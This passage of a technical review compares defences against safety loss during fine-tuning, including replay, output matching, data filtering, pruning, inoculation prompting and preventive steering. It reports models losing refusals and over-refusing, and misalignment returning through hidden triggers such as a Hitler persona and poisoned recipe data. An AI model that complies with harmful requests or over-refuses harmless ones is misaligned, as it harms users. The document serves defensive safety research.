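For learning without forgetting, the reported compliance rates with 10% harmful data are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, which may be a mistake in the tables. With 20% harmful data in the maths set, the rate jumped to 55.6%.

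Gradient projection almost eliminated the damage from ordinary data but was much less effective against harmful data. This might be expected, since the method only prevents interference, while harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse. Output matching worked far better against harmful data, with a rate of only 4.8% when harmful examples made up 30% of the maths data. With 10% harmful data, it kept the rate to 3.5% using 50 safety examples, although the training set contained about 500 harmful ones.

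Output matching can have a large effect with few examples partly because the loss averages the safety examples separately and gives them their own weight, so 50 of them can influence training about as much as 250. In a simple mixture like the one Qi and colleagues used, each refusal is one example among thousands, which may be why replay helped so little with Alpaca.

These results support output matching as a defence, but they provide little evidence about what caused the damage. Alssum and colleagues treat safety loss as forgetting, yet the same remedy also worked when a third or nearly a third of the data trained the model to comply with harmful requests.

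### Remembering refusals or learning new ones

Comparing the repaired model with the original, including the original's faults, is a better way to find out what replay does. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses two chat models with opposite faults. Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B complied with only 5.8% but refused 72.4% of a difficult set of harmless requests.

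Each model was fine-tuned on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the protected runs added the same 500 safety examples to each task, made up of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked suspicious. One version of each model was trained on supplied answers to these requests, another was trained to match the original model's outputs, and a third was trained on both. The table gives averages over three task orders.

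| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and plain replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

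The original Mistral model complied with half of the harmful requests, but after plain replay it complied with almost none. Replay must therefore have taught it new refusals, not just preserved the old ones. Output matching came much closer to preserving the models' original behavior. Mistral's rate of compliance with harmful requests and Llama's rate of refusing harmless ones both stayed close to their original levels.

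The internal measurements support the same conclusion, at least for Llama. Removing each model's own refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after output matching, but only 6% after plain replay. The replayed model seems to refuse through a different mechanism, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that another direction, or the same method at another layer, might still account for those refusals. In Mistral the contrast was smaller, with 42% for the original, 32% after output matching and 19% after plain replay.

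They also tested SafeLoRA, a projection method that uses no safety examples. It uses the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's to estimate what safety training changed, and adjusts fine-tuning updates that stray too far from that difference. On the fine-tuned Llama models, it lowered average harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

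Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but a comparison with Llama's original rates suggests that the model partly returned to its old behaviour. The projection reversed 55% of the rise in harmful compliance and 53% of the fall in over-refusal, as we would expect if it undid part of the fine-tuning. No one showed the model any refusals, so it could not have learned them from examples. The two percentages may be close partly by luck, because the rates come from different tests.

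SafeLoRA did not reduce Mistral's harmful compliance at the same setting, where the rate was 72.4% with the projection and 69.6% without it. In a separate run with one task order, projecting every update lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's. The team did not check whether the projected models could still do their new tasks. The weight difference covers far more than refusals, so the method may also restore many other behaviors.

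Without protection, the order of the tasks strongly affected harmful compliance. Training on science questions first raised Llama's harmful compliance only to 10.4%, but the models that trained on them last ended at 47.7% on average. Someone who tests a remedy after a single task could therefore badly underestimate the rise in harmful compliance it will need to prevent. Plain replay combined with output matching kept harmful compliance below the original level in all six orders.

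### Which refusals to replay

Because safety examples are expensive to collect, Pham and colleagues studied which ones improve safety most. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They first found that 50 refusals of harmful requests improved safety more than 50 careful answers or 50 responses to harmless requests. They then chose refusals evenly from different categories of harm.

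With 150 safety examples chosen this way, the average harm score was 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 for 150 random examples and 2.37 for none. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.53 for chosen examples and 0.57 for random ones, so careful selection matters mainly when examples are scarce. The 150 examples made up less than 1% of the training data, which suggests that replay can work on Alpaca with few safety examples.

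The paper presents this as preventing catastrophic forgetting, but its main model appears to have been the pretrained Llama-2, which had little safety training to forget. If so, the experiment mostly shows how efficiently a model can learn to refuse.

Pham and colleagues also ran a smaller, more direct test, training both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 on the same data. With 50 well-chosen refusals, the base version had a harm score of 2.00 and the chat version 1.14. With 100, the scores were 1.57 and 0.70. The chat version was much safer at both points, so some of its safety training probably survived. But the extra 50 refusals lowered the two scores by almost the same amount, 0.43 and 0.44, which gives no sign that they worked better on the version with earlier safety training to recover. Scores without any added refusals would show how much of the gap existed before replay began.

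### Protecting the whole refusal

The models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data often began with a refusal and then complied. Their defence, SAFEHOLD, therefore protects both the start of a refusal and the rest of it. Before fine-tuning, the provider picks eight harmful requests and writes one stock refusal for all of them. Every training step then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{user}}+0.6\,L_{\text{start}}+1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

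The middle term, a form of output matching, is the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions for the first token of the answer to each of the eight requests. The last term is plain replay, which trains the model to produce the complete stock refusal.

After training on 300 harmful examples without protection, five models' average compliance with harmful coding requests was 95%. SafeMERGE, which tries to restore refusals after training by merging some layers with those of the original model, only reduced this to 83%, whereas compliance was 23% when SAFEHOLD was used during training. The SafeMERGE result is evidence against the assumption that old weights will bring refusals back after harmful training, though it comes from a single implementation.

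The original models had complied with 52% of the same requests, so SAFEHOLD made them safer than they were before fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 84% to 9% on one of the three tests. As with Mistral, the model must have learned refusals it never had before.

Tian and colleagues also tried the parts separately:

| Protection | Average harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Matching the original model's first token | 71.9% |
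| Matching the first token and training the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Training the whole refusal | 43.3% |
| Matching the first token and training the whole refusal (SAFEHOLD) | 23.1% |

The part that preserves the original model's behaviour had the smallest effect by itself, while the part that teaches a refusal was enough to bring compliance below the original level. This fits their earlier finding that harmful training damages more than the first few words. The result may also mean that eight examples of a first token are too little to preserve much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched whole answers to 500 requests, and this alone kept models near their starting point, although their task data were harmless.

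### The cost in over-refusal

The main drawback of these remedies is over-refusal. Like the toy model after its crude repair, a real model can refuse harmful requests again but also refuse too many harmless ones. Plain replay raised Mistral's over-refusal rate from 13.0% to 66.4%, but anyone who tested only harmful requests would have judged the remedy a complete success.

The problem doesn't show up in scores on the new task either. In the same experiment, Mistral's average code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of replay and without replay. A model can do well on the new task and still refuse most of the awkward but innocent questions its users ask.

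The measured effect of plain replay on refusals of harmless requests also depends on the test. The original Llama already refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless requests, which left little room for an increase, and replay raised the rate only to 77.2%. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests that sound alarming, replay raised the refusal rate from 4.8% to 24.9%.

Alssum and colleagues found smaller side effects. After maths training with 10% harmful data, the unprotected model refused 1.3% of harmless requests and the model with output matching refused 14.4%. They don't compare these rates with the safety-trained model's rate before fine-tuning, which a tester would need to tell whether output matching caused the unnecessary refusals or preserved a fault the model already had.

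SAFEHOLD seems to avoid the problem, with 2.7% over-refusal on XSTest compared with 4.3% for the original models. But this result depends on the exact weight of the refusal term. Halving the weight raised average over-refusal to 13.3%, and doubling it raised the average to 15.7%. An increase in both directions is strange, and each setting had only one training run. The 2.7% may be partly due to a lucky choice of setting, and I would want to see it repeated with other seeds before relying on it.

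Including harmless requests in the replay data somewhat reduces over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests from 30% to 50% in two of the Mistral runs that combined both kinds of replay, over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 6 points and 1 point. The models still refused about half of the difficult harmless requests.

A developer should measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal in the original chat model before choosing a remedy. If both rates were acceptable, output matching on whole answers is the better choice because it aims to preserve them. If the original model was already too compliant, output matching will preserve that fault. Plain replay can correct it, but this is new safety training, so the developer should test the model as thoroughly as a new one.

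## Remedies that assume compliance was learned

If fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests, protecting its old refusals doesn't remove the training examples that taught it. A developer who suspects this can remove those examples, prepare the model so that harmful answers are harder to learn, or delete the weights that produce such answers. A developer can also deliberately make the model misbehave during training, so that training changes its weights less. With most of these methods, as with the remedies for forgetting, a developer whose model is already damaged must start again from the original chat model.

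### Filtering the data

DataShield, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built, scores each training example by how far it should move the model towards compliance:

$$\text{score}=\big(\bar{\mathbf h}(y')-\bar{\mathbf h}(y)\big)\cdot\mathbf v$$

Here *y′* is the answer in the training data, *y* is the answer the original model would have given, **h̄** is the average activation over an answer at one layer, and **v** is the compliance direction. Generating an answer to every request would be slow, so in practice the activation at the last token of the prompt replaces the average over the original model's answer.

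To test the scores, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 Alpaca examples at a time. The model complied with 63.8% of harmful requests after training on the highest-scoring examples, 36.8% after a random selection and 1.5% after the lowest-scoring ones. The original model had complied with 12.8%, so training on the lowest-scoring examples made it safer. Perhaps many of those examples are cautious answers that taught it to refuse.

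In a more realistic test, they removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples. The table gives harmful compliance rates on the same set of requests.

| Model and data | Original model | After training on all examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
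| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |

The table omits Qwen on Dolly because its unfiltered results on all three safety tests are identical to another filter's results for Llama 3, which suggests a copying error.

On Alpaca, filtering with DataShield prevented 58% to 86% of the rise in harmful compliance. The choice of examples mattered, since another filter that also removed a fifth of the data lowered Llama-3.1's rate only from 61.8% to 58.3%. On Dolly, DataShield prevented 29% to 48% of the rise, so most of the damage came from examples it had kept. Filtering can't do much when nearly every example contributes a little to harmful compliance, or when any training would cause the damage.

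Screening fine-tuning data for harmful content does not reliably keep a model safe. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest, the model complied with 66.8% of harmful requests, compared with 37.0% when it was trained on random examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

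### Making harmful answers harder to learn

Three methods from 2024 try to prepare the chat model in advance. Vaccine, by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, disturbs the model's activations during safety training in the most damaging way possible, within a set size, and trains the model to give safe answers anyway. Booster, from the same group, adds a term for harmful answers to the safety loss:

$$L=L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)\right],\qquad g=\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

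The bracketed term is the progress that one step of harmful training would make. Keeping it small ensures that an attacker's first steps achieve little. Tamper-resistant training, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates whole fine-tuning attacks instead of a single step, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks fail.

Vaccine could help under either diagnosis because it protects against disturbances in general, while Booster and tamper-resistant training mainly guard against harmful examples. However, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites two later tests that found defences of this general kind were not robust. One likely weakness is that preparing a model for simulated attacks does not guarantee protection against an attack with different settings.

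### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tried deleting weights instead, mainly to find out how models produce harmful answers. They first disabled each chat model's refusals to obtain harmful answers from it. Then they scored each weight *W* by

$$I=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where *L* is the loss on those answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −*I*, so a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answers. They took the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary Alpaca requests, and set the rest to zero. This pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

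Deleting the weights for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. Deleting those for malware, for example, greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while deleting random weights of similar size had no effect. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially, but hardly any were shared with the weights for trivia questions. A shared mechanism would help explain why training a model on one kind of harm leads it to produce others.

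Safety training seems to make this mechanism easier to separate from other abilities. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most 5 points, it reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 47.5% in the base version.

They also fine-tuned the original and pruned models on Dolly. Their harm score runs from 0 to 1 and gives vague answers little credit, so failing to refuse isn't enough for a high score. The table's scores from before fine-tuning come from a separate test of plain English requests.

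| Model | Unpruned, before → after Dolly | Pruned, before → after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated the damage in Llama. In Qwen2.5-32B it reduced the final score from 0.224 to 0.153, but only because the pruned model was safer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.140 in the pruned model and 0.129 in the unpruned one, so pruning gave no visible protection against fine-tuning itself.

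The pruning that protected Llama also made it refuse 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The pruned Qwen models refused at most 1.4% of these questions, though the smaller one apologised in 73.0% of its replies, usually before answering. Llama also misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

Some of Llama's improvement after fine-tuning on Dolly may therefore come from a stronger tendency to refuse. To test whether pruning had any other effect, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in the pruned models and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Llama's harm score was 0.35, compared with 0.67 without pruning, so pruning had also impaired the harmful answers themselves. They didn't run this check on the models fine-tuned on Dolly.

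The results suggest that the chat models could already give harmful answers before fine-tuning. Disabling refusals in Llama, with no further training, raised its harm score to 0.69, more than twice its score after fine-tuning on Dolly. Ordinary fine-tuning exposed this ability without necessarily teaching it. A loss of refusals could account for all the harm that followed, although 0.69 is close to an upper limit because the researchers removed the number of weights that made the model most harmful. The model might still have learned to comply, since that requires only a new tendency to use an ability it already had.

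Pruning works less well when the data clearly teach compliance. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, though some of these answers had numbered steps but no usable content.

It also reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues had more success with a different set of weights, which they found by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and examining its answers. Deleting these weights from the original model before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment in every case, and the model could still learn the bad advice. A model that answers harmful requests therefore probably needs a different remedy from one with a harmful character.

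### Supplying the bad behaviour during training

Preventive steering comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting, which Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested, serves the same purpose with an instruction to misbehave, which the developer drops after training. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced this method in separate 2025 papers, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

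The toy model shows why this could work. In that model, the gradient from an example that answers a harmful request equals the probability of refusing it. If an instruction lowers that probability from 98% to 10%, the example changes the weights only about a tenth as much. But if the model still refuses 95% of the time with the instruction, the example teaches compliance almost as strongly as it would without it.

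Experiments fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly also do more to prevent the model from learning it. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a failed attempt to inoculate a chat model against hate speech, in which the model refused to produce any during training even when prompted to.

This is a serious limitation for harmful compliance, because chat models refuse harmful requests by design. To get around it, Riché and colleagues train a small add-on to show the unwanted behaviour, attach it with its weights frozen while the model learns the new task, and then remove it. The add-on worked in all three of their cases where prompts could not bring out the behaviour, and preventive steering worked in two of them.

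Inoculation prompting has also worked well in real training. Riché and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in the emergent misalignment that arose when models learned to cheat on their training tasks. However, much of the behavior it suppresses can return. Tan and colleagues inoculated models against insecure code, then brought misalignment back with prompts about writing code, including one that mentioned only secure code.

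In an extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that make it identify as Hitler when a request uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers, while seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%, and some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. In a different experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the misalignment that the inoculation prompt could trigger, from 21.6% to 11.6%. Riché and colleagues' add-ons left fewer and weaker triggers than prompts did.

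Preventive steering can change refusals in unexpected ways. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on answers that made things up and, separately, on sycophantic answers. The table compares harmful compliance without steering and with the strongest steering they tried.

| Model | Made-up answers | Sycophantic answers |
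|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against made-up answers during training prevented most of the harmful compliance, but scores on a measure of making things up were still between 70% and 95%. The steering vector may partly represent a readiness to answer anything, since a model that makes things up is answering when it should decline. If so, supplying that readiness during training would leave less of it for the weights to learn, which would be evidence that compliance was learned.

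But the vector might have made the models more likely to refuse in general, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. The steered Qwen models still complied with about 25% to 43% of another set of harmful requests. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering changed, so checking only those scores would have missed all of these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

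### The two families on the same damage

Remedies are hard to compare across papers. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out, the papers on SafeLoRA and a similar method used different training settings, harmful requests and judges. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared remedies more directly in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with a different protection each time. The table shows their results averaged over the four subjects.

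| Protection | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty for moving the activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| 5% extra harmless examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
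| 5% extra harmless examples, chosen to counter misalignment | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

The first four protections are meant to preserve the original model, while the last two supply the bad behaviour during training. Both approaches can nearly eliminate broad misalignment, so a developer can't choose between them from the diagnosis alone. The penalty on activations barely changed the results in the table, but it may just have been too weak.

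The added examples stopped the misalignment from spreading but did not change the harmful advice on the trained subject. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they want customers to be able to train a model on unusual tasks, but it would be a failure for a developer who didn't know that the data were harmful. They chose example answers that were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. They then removed most of the refusals, which had made answers less coherent, so the protection did not depend on teaching the model to refuse.

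Each method also has its own side effects. The penalty on predictions prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. The model scored at most 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, though it still learned to answer questions in Faroese. Preventive steering allowed the model to learn both tasks but severely impaired reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on school maths normally raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering towards evil, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting did not harm reinforcement learning.

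Riché and colleagues had less success with the penalty, which did worst overall across their nine tasks. Their training data also taught a good habit that they wanted to spread, such as answering in French, and a penalty on all changes suppresses that too. Their confidence intervals were wide, however.

The penalty's protection may not last either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) used a similar penalty to teach a model narrow bad behaviour without the broad kind. But the broad solution fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances, and Kaczér and colleagues note that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad behaviour back.

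These comparisons concern changes in character, so they don't show which approach would better protect refusals from ordinary fine-tuning, where the case that models forget their refusals is stronger.

### Remedies for either diagnosis

A detector outside the fine-tuned weights can work whichever explanation is right, because fine-tuning can't alter it. A provider could check requests with a separate moderation model, or run Zhao and colleagues' detector on the original chat model. The provider should check answers as well as requests, to catch a harmful character. Subtly bad advice could still get through, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the detector.

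Repeating the fine-tuning with gentler settings doesn't require a diagnosis either, since it has helped with both ordinary and identity-shifting data.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes learned compliance for lost refusals may hide the problem. Adding harmless data can do this, as it did with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have released this model and probably trained the next one on the same recipes.

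Mistaking lost refusals for learned compliance is easier to notice, because the model keeps answering harmful requests in ordinary tests. The mistake mostly wastes effort and makes the model less useful. The developer might throw away a fifth of the data and still have a model that complies with about half of harmful requests, as happened with Dolly. Pruning could make the model refuse innocent financial questions, and preventive steering could stop it from learning maths, even though a modest number of well-chosen refusals might have been enough.
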